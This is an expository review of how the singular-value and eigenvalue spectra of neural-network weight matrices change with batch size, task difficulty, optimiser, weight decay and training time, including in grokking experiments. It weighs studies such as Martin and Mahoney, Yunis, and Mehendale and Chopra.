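Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates per epoch and the noise in each update. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch contains 100 updates at a batch size of 500 and 25,000 at a batch size of 2. Over 100 epochs, the totals are 10,000 and 2.5 million. The random error of a gradient estimated from b images shrinks roughly as 1/√b, so it is about 16 times larger with 2 images than with 500.

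With a fixed learning rate, both differences let the small-batch network move farther from its starting weights. A signal becomes visible in the ESD only after it passes a threshold, so a layer trained with batches of 500 might end random-like because it has not yet moved far enough. Alternatively, the noise itself might shape the tail, although heavy tails can also arise in training without mini-batch noise. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

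Martin and Mahoney acknowledge much of this in the journal version. They say that they did not tune the other settings and that they do not regard batch size as special, since varying the learning rate would have had the same effect. They reject the suggestion of changing the learning rate along with the batch size because they wanted to vary only one setting. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that all five shapes can occur, but it doesn't identify what causes them.

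They also repeated the runs for ten times as long and found "substantially the same results". At a batch size of 250, 1,000 epochs contain 200,000 updates, more than the 156,250 in 100 epochs at a batch size of 32. If the longer run used all those updates and still ended random-like, the number of updates cannot fully explain why the smaller batches produced spikes. But the stopping rule may have ended some runs early, and they report the check in only one sentence. The check is also weak evidence for the most extreme comparison, because 1,000 epochs at a batch size of 500 contain only as many updates as four epochs at a batch size of 2.

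An independent experiment casts some doubt on the random-like result. Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, trained MiniAlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate and momentum, at batch sizes from 16 to 256. They also found that larger batches brought the spectrum closer to the MP law, but they report that all the spectra remained visibly different from it, whereas Martin and Mahoney found a pure MP shape at batch size 250. Meng and Yao trained for 248 epochs and used different software defaults for the starting weights, and either could account for the difference. The batch size at which a layer stops looking random is probably not a stable property of the network.

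The argument about accuracy has also weakened. In 2018, Martin and Mahoney presented the phases as an explanation of the generalisation gap, the tendency of networks trained with large batches to do worse on unseen data. In 2021, they said only that their results "suggest" an explanation, and they disclaimed any strong causal claim. They cited a large 2018 study by Christopher Shallue and colleagues, which found that batch size in itself does not make networks worse on unseen data, given enough computing power. A good test would be to tune large-batch networks until they match the accuracy of small-batch ones and then compare their spectra. If the tuned networks were still random-like, the phase would not explain the gap.

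Some later papers state the result without these caveats. For example, Preen and Smith write that settings such as batch size "have been shown to move models through these phases". This is true of the end states of MiniAlexNet, but it could easily be read as a general law about training.

### The difficulty of the task

Meng and Yao also moved spectra between phases without changing the batch size. They generated artificial data in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the average distance between the centres divided by the spread of each cloud). They sorted spectra into three types instead of the five main phases: light tail (which matches the MP law apart from separate spikes), heavy tail, and a bulk transition between the two.

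The table gives their results for a 1024 by 512 layer of a network that sorts such data into eight classes. Each entry is a range of signal-to-noise ratios:

| Batch size | Heavy tail | Bulk transition | Light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Up to 3.9 | 4.0 to 5.9 | 6.0 and above |
| 64 | Up to 2.5 | 2.6 to 5.1 | 5.2 and above |
| 256 | Up to 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.9 | 4.0 and above |

Smaller batches again tended to produce heavier tails, which supports Martin and Mahoney's main observation. But at any of these batch sizes, the same layer could develop a heavy or a light tail depending on how hard the classes were to separate. The phase therefore depends on the data, the network and the training settings together.

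This also complicates the link between heavy tails and quality. At a batch size of 16, Meng and Yao label the spectra of three networks light-tailed when trained on handwritten digits, with test accuracies of 99 per cent, and heavy-tailed when trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64 to 81 per cent. CIFAR-10 is a harder task, so the lower accuracies don't show that heavy tails are harmful, and comparing phases across tasks is a poor way to judge which network is better trained. With noisy artificial data, they found that heavy tails accompanied overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data. They conclude that a heavy tail may indicate either useful structure or trouble.

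### Replacing the visual calls

In 2018, Martin and Mahoney wrote that the best way to automate the choice of bulk edge "remains open". Meng and Yao replaced one of the visual calls with a number. They measure the distance between the histogram p̂ of a layer's n eigenvalues and the best-fitting MP density,

s = ∫ |p̂(λ) − p_MP(λ)| dλ

where the integral runs over the range of the MP curve. They reject the MP law if s exceeds

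s* = 0.4 · √(ln n) / n^(1/3)

For the 384 eigenvalues of MiniAlexNet's first dense layer, the threshold is 0.13, which corresponds to roughly 7 per cent of the eigenvalues lying in the wrong place. They chose the factor 0.4. They use the test to end training once s has exceeded the threshold at three consecutive checks, which requires no test data. On noisy artificial data, this gave much higher test accuracy than training to the end. On real images, it saved a lot of training time but slightly reduced accuracy.

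The distance is good at detecting changes in the bulk but not at classifying spikes. Nine spikes make up only 2.3 per cent of 384 eigenvalues, so they would barely affect s, and s could not tell bleeding-out from bulk+spikes. To separate the heavy tail from the bulk transition, Meng and Yao look at the gap between the bulk and the main group of spikes, and require only that it be "large enough". Some of their labels also conflict. A summary table calls MiniAlexNet's spectrum on handwritten digits at a batch size of 16 light-tailed, whereas the text calls it a bulk transition. They also use "rank collapse" in a different sense, for a spike so large that the bulk looks like a needle on the plot, which can happen without any eigenvalue being zero.

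More recent work mostly uses the tail exponent to classify layers. Martin and Hinrichs call a layer weakly heavy-tailed if α is above 6, heavy-tailed if it is between 2 and 6, and very heavy-tailed if it is between 1 and 2. These cut-offs make the classification reproducible. Both InceptionV3 layers count as heavy-tailed, which removes the conflict between the earlier labels. However, the result now depends on a fit that is unreliable for exponents as high as those of the two layers. The cut-offs also don't cover the first three phases, which still require an MP curve and a decision about which eigenvalues lie outside it.

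Hadfield, summarising this line of work, associates α below 2 with overfitting, so the heaviest tails no longer count as the best when the scale is defined by the exponent. Hadfield also describes the classes as a sequence in time, with α falling steadily "as training continues". The batch-size experiment did not test this change over time, and at a batch size of 16 the first dense layer stopped at bulk+spikes.

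## How spectra change during training in different architectures

The batch-size experiment compared networks at the end of training. To find out whether a spectrum passes through distinct stages, researchers have to save the weights repeatedly during a run. Several groups have done this for image, speech and language networks, and mostly found that the spectrum changes quickly at first and then drifts slowly. Many of the abrupt changes coincided with a change in the learning rate.

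### What would count as a stage

In Martin and Mahoney's three-layer network, one layer's stable rank fell from 128 to 57 during training. Suppose the rank decays exponentially toward 57 with a time constant of ten epochs. It then passes 100 after about 5 epochs and 70 after about 17, so the choice between these thresholds shifts the start of a new training phase by 12 epochs, and no property of the network favors either one. If the rank instead drops within a single epoch, both thresholds place the start in that epoch.

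A genuine change-point should not depend on the choice of threshold. It should recur when training starts from different random weights, appear in several layers, and not simply follow the training schedule. If the spectrum jumps whenever the learning rate drops, the jump is real, but the schedule determined when it happened. A change that fails these tests is better described as drift, even if it is fast at first.

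### Four architectures

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) followed four kinds of network through training. The thesis's chapter on spectra first circulated in 2024. VGG-16, a convolutional network (ConvNet), classified CIFAR-10 images. A UNet, which shrinks an image and then expands it, learned to generate handwritten digits. An LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, transcribed speech. A Transformer language model with about 160 million parameters learned from Wikipedia articles. Yunis averaged each result over three random seeds.

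The rank measure is a variant of the entropy measures above. With σᵢ for the singular values, R for the rank and pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, it is

normalised effective rank = −(1/R) · Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This formula uses the singular values without squaring them, leaves out the exponential, and divides by R where the usual scaling divides by ln R. Its maximum is therefore ln R/R, or 0.065 for a layer with 64 singular values and 0.012 for one with 512. Layers of different sizes can't be compared on this scale, and Yunis notes that the blocks of colour in the VGG plot probably reflect layer size. A layer can be compared with itself earlier in training, but the scale is compressed. Halving the effective rank, in the usual sense, of a matrix with 768 equal singular values would lower the entropy by only about 10 per cent.

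In all four networks, effective rank fell in nearly every matrix during training. Yunis shows this in heat maps without giving percentages, so the size of the decrease is much less certain than its direction. VGG's rank fell in sharp steps, which Yunis attributes to tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 82, 120 and 160. Yunis describes no comparable steps in the other three networks.

Effective rank fell because large singular values grew faster than small ones, much as in a deep linear network, where a mode's growth rate depends on its current strength. Yunis saw similar behaviour in Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's singular values also shrank later in training.

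Yunis then deleted half of the singular values in every matrix except the last, without retraining. Keeping the top half left the loss close to that of the full network, but keeping the bottom half did not. This is weaker evidence for low rank than it may seem, because the top half of a random square matrix's singular values accounts for 89 per cent of the sum of squares. It does show that the small singular values together matter little, even when they are removed from all these matrices at once.

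### When the singular directions settle

The theory of deep linear networks usually assumes that neighbouring layers are balanced, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which makes the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next. Yunis measured this match in the four networks. It was absent at the start, appeared weakly in the strongest directions soon after, and then mostly became more diffuse. The singular values of these networks behave somewhat like those of a linear network, but the standard derivation doesn't explain why, because it relies on this match.

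Yunis also compared each singular direction with its final version, using

sⱼ(t) = |uⱼ(t)·uⱼ(T)| × |vⱼ(t)·vⱼ(T)|

where uⱼ and vⱼ are the output and input directions of the j-th largest singular value and T is the last step. The strongest directions settled well before the weak ones. Part of this gap may come from the score itself, which matches directions by their position in the ranking. If two singular values swap places, both scores fall from 1 to 0 although neither direction has turned. Swaps are more likely among the weak singular values, which tend to lie close together.

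*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), an early study of the Pythia checkpoints by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a different impression. It lists the 20 word fragments most strongly associated with each of the top 30 directions, and these lists matched their final versions only late in training. The two results are compatible because small turns in a direction that is nearly in place can still change which fragments make the list, and the top directions can settle before the weak ones but still late in training.

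Other experiments link the top singular directions to whether two trained networks can be averaged. Yunis trained pairs of networks that shared the beginning of a run and then saw the data in different orders. When the networks separated late enough, though still within the first few epochs, averaging their weights did not raise the loss, and they shared their top singular directions. Pairs that separated too early had neither property. Adding enough random noise to the weights after the separation point removed both properties.

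The thesis concludes that runs commit to different solutions gradually, rather than at a change-point after which the outcome is fixed. Yunis had looked for a change-point in earlier experiments on smaller networks, using measures of the local curvature of the loss, and found no visible change at the point where averaging began to work.

Pruning experiments also suggest that the top directions matter. When Yunis kept only the largest 5 per cent of VGG's final weights, many of the top directions survived. A random selection with the same number of weights in each layer preserved far fewer. Yunis then rewound the network to epoch 4 and retrained it twice, keeping only the weights in one selection each time. The network trained much better with the large-weight selection, and its top directions developed roughly as in the full network.

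### Few outputs and many outputs

Rank can fall because a few eigenvalues leave a fixed bulk or because the bulk changes shape. Lauditi and colleagues found both, depending on the task. They trained ResNets with widths from 256 to 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10. In the layer they plotted, the bulk stayed on its original Marchenko–Pastur (MP) curve through thousands of steps, while a few eigenvalues moved out of the bulk. These outliers changed in nearly the same way during training at every width.

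Their theory explains this in two stages. After T steps with batches of B examples, a hidden weight matrix is its starting matrix plus BT suitably scaled outer products gφᵀ. If the layer becomes infinitely wide while BT stays fixed, the neurons behave like independent draws from the same random process. The layer can then be described by a limited set of averages, which measure how similar the vectors g and φ are at different steps and how strongly they respond to the starting weights.

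These averages go into a matrix A(z) with four rows for every outer product. A value z above the bulk is an outlier eigenvalue if the determinant of A(z) is zero. There are no outliers before training, and the BBP transition occurs at the step when the first one appears. The bulk stays fixed in this theory because a finite number of outer products can't change the distribution of infinitely many eigenvalues.

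The calculation soon becomes impractical, since a thousand steps with batches of 128 would give A(z) 512,000 rows. Lauditi and colleagues therefore checked the numerical predictions on small networks with ten inputs, and the predictions worked well there. The ResNet result agrees with the general picture but doesn't test the predicted positions.

When outliers appear in the spectrum also depends on how the network is scaled. A recipe called μP adjusts the learning rate and the size of the output so that layers of different widths learn at a similar pace. In deep linear networks, outliers appeared at much more consistent times across widths under μP than under an older recipe.

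The bulk did not stay fixed on harder tasks. In a width-256 ResNet trained to classify ImageNet images, the bulk moved towards smaller eigenvalues and a tail grew beyond the MP edge. A fixed bulk plus a few outliers also could not describe the final spectra of small GPT-style language models with widths from 192 to 1,536. Lauditi and colleagues show the language models' spectra only before and after training, not at stages in between.

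They suspect that the number of outputs is responsible, because in the linear version of their theory each output adds its own outer product at each step. Ten classes therefore add few directions compared with a width of 256 or more. ImageNet's thousand classes exceed the width of 256, and the language models' vocabulary is far larger than any of their widths.

To explore this idea, they built a toy model in which a linear network takes one gradient step towards random targets. The number of outputs C grows in proportion to the number of inputs D. For two layers and a very large width, the largest eigenvalue approaches

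λ_max = 1 + γ²(1 + √(D/C))²

where γ sets the strength of learning. The 1 comes from the starting weights, whose eigenvalues all lie near 1 when the layer is much wider than its input. The rest is the upper edge of an MP law for the random targets, with aspect ratio C/D.

When γ = 1 and D = 1,000, having 10 outputs gives ten eigenvalues between about 82 and 122, with the other 990 near 1. With 4,000 outputs, all 1,000 eigenvalues are spread between 1.25 and 3.25. The total added to the eigenvalues is about the same in both cases, so the number of outputs alone determines whether the spectrum has a few outliers or a reshaped bulk.

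The toy model covers only a single step, and real tasks don't have random targets. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in their images and amount of data, as well as in the number of classes. A large number of outputs can't be necessary for a reshaped bulk, because Meng and Yao produced heavy tails with eight classes, and Martin and Mahoney's ten-class network lost its clean bulk at small batch sizes. A cleaner test would train the same network twice on the same ImageNet images, once with a thousand fine labels and once with ten coarse ones.

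### Language models over time

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, make the strongest case for stages. They trained two GPT-2 models and two LLaMA models, with between 124 million and 2 billion parameters. To follow the shape of a spectrum regardless of its scale, they divided the singular values by their sum and measured how far the resulting list s moved:

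Δ(t) = ‖s(t+1) − s(t)‖

In the smallest GPT-2, Δ peaked at around 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to about 4. Δ then dropped to about 0.0001 as the loss entered its long, slow decline. The same pattern appeared in attention and feed-forward layers, in all four models, and with both AdamW and Muon.

The observation that the two slowdowns coincide is solid, but the claim that the spectrum enters a new stage is harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues give only approximate times for stabilisation, and the spectrum can keep changing even when Δ is small. For a random 768 by 768 matrix, s has a Euclidean norm of about 0.04. If each step moved s by 0.0001 in the same direction, the total movement would equal that norm after about 400 steps.

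They also compare each checkpoint with the end of training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that differ only in scale. The similarity approached 1 much sooner for the singular values than for the weights. But it also starts much higher for the singular values, because even two unrelated random matrices of the same size have a similarity near 1 between their sorted singular values, compared with near 0 between their weights.

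Their theorem also suggests drift. It bounds Δ by a multiple of the learning rate divided by the size of the weights, so the spectrum must change more slowly as the weights grow, even without a sudden event. The proof covers a single attention layer whose weights grow at every step, whereas Conjecture found that the feed-forward weights in Pythia grew, peaked and then shrank, at least in the smaller models.

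The Pythia checkpoints show another possible change-point about 20,000 steps into a run of some 140,000, when the histogram of the attention weights changed fairly suddenly from a bell curve to a more sharply peaked shape at every model size. Around the same point, the distance of some attention weights from their starting values also changed abruptly. Conjecture suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused this second change but did not confirm it. The recurrence across sizes is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because all Pythia models see the same data in the same order. The histogram also describes individual weights rather than the spectrum. The feed-forward spectra already had a power-law-like shape by the first checkpoint, at 1,000 steps.

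Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied much longer training, comparing one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models after 20 billion, 100 billion, 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) had begun to form a power-law tail. From 100 billion onwards, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the MP law nor a power law describes. The size of the weights also peaked at around 100 billion tokens, and some layers developed a much lower effective rank than the others.

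The first three models in this apparent transition come from separate runs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the comparison has the same weakness as the batch-size experiment. Four token budgets are also too few to distinguish a jump at 100 billion tokens from a gradual change between 20 and 100 billion.

The study is evidence against the heavy-tailed phase being the natural end point of training. Feed-forward spectra stayed close to a power law, but the fit was already good after 20 billion tokens and got worse with more training, even as the models improved. It is also difficult to tell when a spectrum starts to follow a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) tracked one attention matrix over many epochs and found that a power law fit better than an exponential, but it could not reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution.

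A model can keep learning while its spectrum stays nearly the same. When Borodin and colleagues continued training models on mathematics, code or instructions, the singular values hardly changed. The adapted models performed just as well after their old singular values were restored, so the new learning was almost entirely in the singular vectors.

### Attention and feed-forward matrices

Each Transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what information to pass along. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, expanding the token's vector with an up-projection and shrinking it again with a down-projection.

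*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix in models of up to 87 million parameters. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The stable rank of the feed-forward down-projections rose while the learning rate was constant and fell only when the learning rate decreased at the end.

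They also trained models without feed-forward layers, and there the attention output matrix gained rank instead. This is good evidence that the rise is related to a matrix's role, since both matrices add new content to each token's running representation. The timing of the rise is less precise because they saved only quarterly checkpoints.

The table puts their results next to those from Pythia and OLMo 2:

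| Matrix | Change during training | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Stable rank settles in the first quarter | Ndubuaku and colleagues |
| Query, key and value together | Outliers keep growing in some blocks, even late in training | Conjecture |
| Attention output | Spectrum stays close to random | Conjecture |
| Attention output, no feed-forward layers | Stable rank rises until the learning rate falls | Ndubuaku and colleagues |
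| Feed-forward | Power-law-like by the first checkpoint, then little change | Conjecture |
| Feed-forward down-projection | Stable rank rises until the learning rate falls | Ndubuaku and colleagues |
| Individual attention heads | Power-law tail first, several peaks in longer runs | Borodin and colleagues |

The results in the table differ partly because they use different measures. A spectrum can keep roughly the same power-law-like shape while its largest eigenvalue shrinks relative to the rest, which raises the stable rank. But no single sequence of phases fits every row, and the spectra of the attention output matrices in Pythia barely changed from their initial shape.

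Weight matrices also differ with depth. Across several pre-trained language models, *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that entropy drops in the last few layers. The attention output and feed-forward down-projection matrices grow almost linearly with depth. In Pythia, the blocks that developed outliers in their query, key and value weights differed between model sizes, so their position is not a fixed feature of the architecture.

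Spectral changes also depend on the training data. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention matrices fell sharply early in language training and then levelled off. Some models trained on formal logical derivations before language. During that earlier stage, their stable rank kept falling with no clear plateau, whereas it levelled off almost at once in models that started with other kinds of symbolic data.

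### AdamW and Muon

The optimiser can determine whether rank falls much during training. Muon, whose updates have nearly equal singular values, tends to leave weights with a higher rank than Adam does. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports this gap throughout a language-model training run, in the query, key and value matrices. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that Muon kept the stable rank of query and attention output matrices two to three times as high as AdamW did, but the value matrices had the same stable rank under both. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also reports higher stable and effective ranks under Muon, in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes.

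Studies report different trends in rank under Muon. *Muon$^p$* (2026) shows a slow decline in effective rank averaged over a model's matrices. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a rise in the feed-forward matrices of a 160-million-parameter model. Both may be right, because the average over all matrices can fall while the effective rank of some matrices rises. Effective rank has room to rise, since a random square matrix has only about 61 per cent of the maximum when effective rank is computed from squared singular values.

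In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, a paper written almost entirely by an AI system under human review, AdamW sharply reduced stable rank in a small language model trained on Shakespeare but not in a small vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Muon preserved stable rank in both, yet AdamW performed better on CIFAR-10, so preserving rank doesn't always improve performance.

These measurements are consistent with spectra reorganising quickly early in training and then drifting in a direction that depends on the matrix and the optimiser. A gradual loss of effective rank describes Yunis's four networks well, and better than a sequence of phases does, but it does not hold for all weight matrices.

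### A sudden fall in rank

The clearest change-point occurs in grokking, when a network suddenly starts to succeed on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Yunis reproduced grokking in a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number) and in a 12-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits from 2,000 examples. In both networks, error on unseen data dropped just as effective rank fell across the weight matrices.

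This fall meets most of the tests for a stage. It is abrupt, many layers take part, and it recurs across seeds, although at a different step in each. But it occurs in small networks under unusual settings. Yunis varied those settings for modular addition:

| Share of examples used for training | Weight decay | Success on unseen data | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Not within the run | No low-rank solution |
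| 30% | 1.0 | Sudden and late | Falls at the same time |
| 70% | None | Gradual | Falls |
| 90% | None | Achieved | Low from early in training |

With few training examples, the network needed weight decay both to reach a low-rank solution and to succeed at the task. With more examples, it reached a low-rank solution without weight decay, and the long delay disappeared.

### How much weight decay contributes

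Weight decay by itself only rescales a matrix, which changes none of the rank measures. It lowers rank only in combination with the gradient, which maintains some directions while others shrink. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values of 1 and the gradient maintains ten of them. When the other 90 have shrunk to 0.5, the stable rank is 32.5, and when they reach 0.1, it is 10.9.

Yunis trained all four networks with weight decay coefficients from 0 to 10. More decay lowered the effective rank in every architecture, until the weights eventually collapsed towards zero. With more decay, deleting the smallest half of the singular values also did less damage. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance on unseen data compared with no decay.

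*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds the same trend in a different measure, the average of one divided by the stable rank. The trend held even for a network that still made many classification errors, so weight decay can evidently lower a network's rank without good performance.

These sweeps show that weight decay can lower rank a great deal, but not how much of the fall it causes at ordinary settings. The coefficients are a poor guide to that. In Yunis's Transformer, the ordinary coefficient is 0.1 and the peak learning rate is 0.0006, so each step at the peak rate shrinks the weights by 0.006%. At that rate, a direction that received no gradient would take about 11,600 steps to halve, which is more than 50 passes through the training text at this batch size. The runs each took under eight hours on one GPU and were probably much shorter than that.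 At the largest coefficient, 10, halving takes only about 116 steps.

VGG's ordinary weight decay coefficient is far smaller, at 0.0001, but its learning rate is 0.1 and momentum multiplies the effect by about ten. Weights along an unused direction would halve in about 18 epochs and shrink to 4 per cent of their original size by the first learning-rate cut at epoch 82. Ordinary weight decay could therefore explain much of the fall in VGG, but probably little of it in the Transformer.

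Rank can also fall without weight decay. The stable rank of Martin and Mahoney's small-batch networks dropped even though training put no penalty on the size of the weights. Yunis trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network fitted both sets of labels perfectly, but its middle layers ended with much lower rank on the true labels. The optimiser and the images were the same, so the difference must come from the regularities that link the images to their true labels.

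## Spectral rank in networks that generalise late

In ordinary training, a network improves on its training data and on unseen data at about the same time, so a change in its spectrum could be related to either. In grokking, the improvement on unseen data comes thousands of steps later, so a spectral phase that reflects memorising should appear early and one that reflects generalising should appear late. Researchers can also compare networks that grok with networks that memorise the same kind of data and never generalise.

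*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) uses grokking as a "causal probe" of this sort. In its modular-arithmetic runs, the network's representations of each class began to cluster shortly before it generalised. But other networks generalised without such clustering, so a property can appear just before generalisation without being necessary for it, which limits what the method can show.

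### Rank after memorising and after generalising

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 30 per cent of the 9,409 possible sums. With a weight decay of 1.0, 29 of 30 runs grokked, which they define as reaching 95 per cent accuracy on the unseen sums. The one run that failed and six runs with weaker weight decay memorised the training sums without generalising, and served as controls.

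All 29 successful runs had memorised their training data by step 250 but grokked at steps ranging from 6,500 to 21,000. A spectral change caused by memorising should therefore occur at about the same step in every run.

The effective rank of the input matrix, which feeds the transformer's feed-forward layer, fell twice. The first fall, to about 60 per cent of the initial value, came from weight decay acting on the random starting weights, and it happened whether or not the run later grokked. Each step multiplied the weights by 0.999, so by step 4,000 only 2 per cent of their starting values remained. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured the change from step 4,000 onwards.

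From that point, the effective rank fell by about 60 per cent in the runs that grokked and by 15 to 23 per cent in the seven that did not. In the runs that grokked, the fall began about 1,900 steps before grokking, when test accuracy averaged 34 per cent, so it overlapped with the rise in accuracy. It was steepest about 900 steps after grokking, whether grokking came early or late.

Only one of the seven controls had the same weight decay as the successful runs, which weakens the comparison. A better comparison is between runs with the same weight decay at the same training step. At step 12,500, the 20 runs that had already grokked needed 32 singular directions on average to account for 99 per cent of the input matrix's squared size. The nine that had yet to grok needed 72, and the one that never grokked needed 86. This is good evidence that the second fall is related to generalising.

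### A network that generalises without losing rank

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a small fully connected network on the same task. The effective rank of its first layer fell by 10.5 per cent in 15 runs that grokked, compared with 1.1 per cent in five runs with random labels. But the random-label networks ended with only 84 per cent training accuracy, so they had not fully memorised their data.

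The fall also started late, on average about 6,400 steps after grokking. Mehendale and Chopra traced it to the optimiser. AdamW divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's size plus a tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Late in training the gradients were so small that ε dominated the sum. AdamW then behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of about 100,000, and the largest singular values grew.

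In three runs continued from step 20,000 with ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸, the effective rank rose slightly, from 115.1 to 117.8, and test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. So this network can generalise perfectly without losing rank.

Weight decay lowered rank in Yunis's networks, but here it nearly eliminated the late fall in rank. Rank fell by 14.9 per cent without weight decay and by 0.5 per cent with a weight decay of 0.1, because weight decay held back the growth of the largest singular values. The network grokked at almost the same step in both cases.

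### Forcing the rank down

If losing rank caused grokking, removing directions in advance might bring it forward. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product AB, where the number of columns of A limits the rank. Factorising a matrix also changes how it trains, so their control was a factorised matrix with no rank limit. They ran each setting five times:

| Rank limit | Input matrix: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
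|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The embedding is the matrix that turns each number into a vector. The finished solution uses about 13 directions of the input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so limits of 16 and above leave enough room for it.

In the fully connected network, factorising alone (the control) brought grokking forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. With a rank limit of 32, the factorised network grokked at step 4,133, which is about a third of the steps the original network needed but later than the control.

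Mehendale and Chopra conclude that rank loss is a "signature of grokking rather than its cause". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that imposing low rank from the start doesn't speed up grokking. With only five runs per setting, the exact delays are uncertain. The embedding results are also erratic, with one of five runs grokking at a rank limit of 32 and four of five at the tighter limit of 24. Unlike ordinary training, a fixed limit also restricts the network before it has found a solution. Testing whether the transformer needs to lose rank would require preventing its rank from falling and seeing whether it still groks.

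Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured the spectral entropy of activations, rather than weights, in a transformer's next-to-last layer. This entropy falls as the activations concentrate in fewer directions. Mixing the representations to keep the entropy high delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps in a larger experiment that also kept the overall size of the weights changing as it normally would. This suggests that concentrated activations help the network generalise, although the mixing may have disrupted learning in other ways. Concentration alone is not enough for grokking, because the entropy also fell in fully connected networks that never grokked.

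A soft penalty on the weights may work differently from a fixed limit. Truong and colleagues cite an experiment by Branton DeMoss and others in which penalising the spectral entropy of the weights induced grokking. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) proposes another, which lets the gradient restore any direction that the task requires. But in Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network, a penalty on the sum of the singular values compressed the first layer early and delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The evidence on penalties is therefore mixed, while the evidence against fixed limits is fairly clear.

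### Singular-value gaps on Dyck and SCAN

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, studied two tasks that don't involve arithmetic, Dyck and SCAN. Dyck uses strings of balanced brackets, and SCAN requires the network to translate short commands into sequences of actions. For each task, Xu trained three transformers with a weight decay of 1.0 and three with none, and tracked the ratio of the largest to the second-largest singular value of a query matrix.

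| Task and weight decay | Runs that grokked | Ratio at grokking | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 1.09 to 1.19 | 1,756 to 3,187 |
| SCAN, 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 1.02 to 1.11 | 6.3 to 12.4 |
| Dyck, none | 0 of 3 | – | Below 1.2 |
| SCAN, none | 0 of 3 | – | Below 1.1 |

So the top two singular values were almost equal at grokking, and the gap between them opened afterwards. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern and calls the gap a "consequence" of grokking, driven by continued weight decay. In one Dyck run, the largest singular value fell only from 1.39 to 1.24, while the second fell from 1.36 to below 0.001.

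These runs can't separate the effects of grokking and weight decay, because every run with decay grokked and no run without it did. A follow-up, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), includes six runs that had weight decay but did not grok. However, it tracks a different matrix, whose rows are successive changes to the weights. The gap between that matrix's second and third singular values shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 grokking runs. Only one of the 24 controls showed a comparable decline. Xu's more general claim that gap changes "precede every grokking event observed" is also about the matrix of weight changes, so it doesn't contradict the late opening of the gap in the weights.

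The order may differ in modular arithmetic. Xu found that the difference between the second and third eigenvalues of the attention weights shrank four- to eightfold before grokking. Weight decay could have caused part of this drop by shrinking the whole matrix. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, which doesn't depend on the matrix's overall scale, rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0.

### Values read at the moment of grokking

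Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, objects to the common shortcut of measuring a network when it groks and treating the result as a property of the finished solution. Truong trained small fully connected networks on modular arithmetic, with the total size of the weights fixed at various levels. The embedding's effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value. In the runs that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7.

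Measuring effective rank at grokking can also hide differences between settings. Two neighbouring settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking but ended at 42 and 12. The network that ended at 42 never fully generalised. The overestimate was smaller on a transformer, where the rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

This affects any claim about how simple a grokked solution is, or which settings produce simpler ones, if the measurements come from the moment of grokking. Truong doesn't identify a published study that reached a wrong conclusion for this reason. Comparisons made at the end of training, such as Mehendale and Chopra's 60 per cent against 15 to 23 per cent, are less affected. But their last run to grok did so only 4,000 steps before training ended, so its rank may still have been falling.

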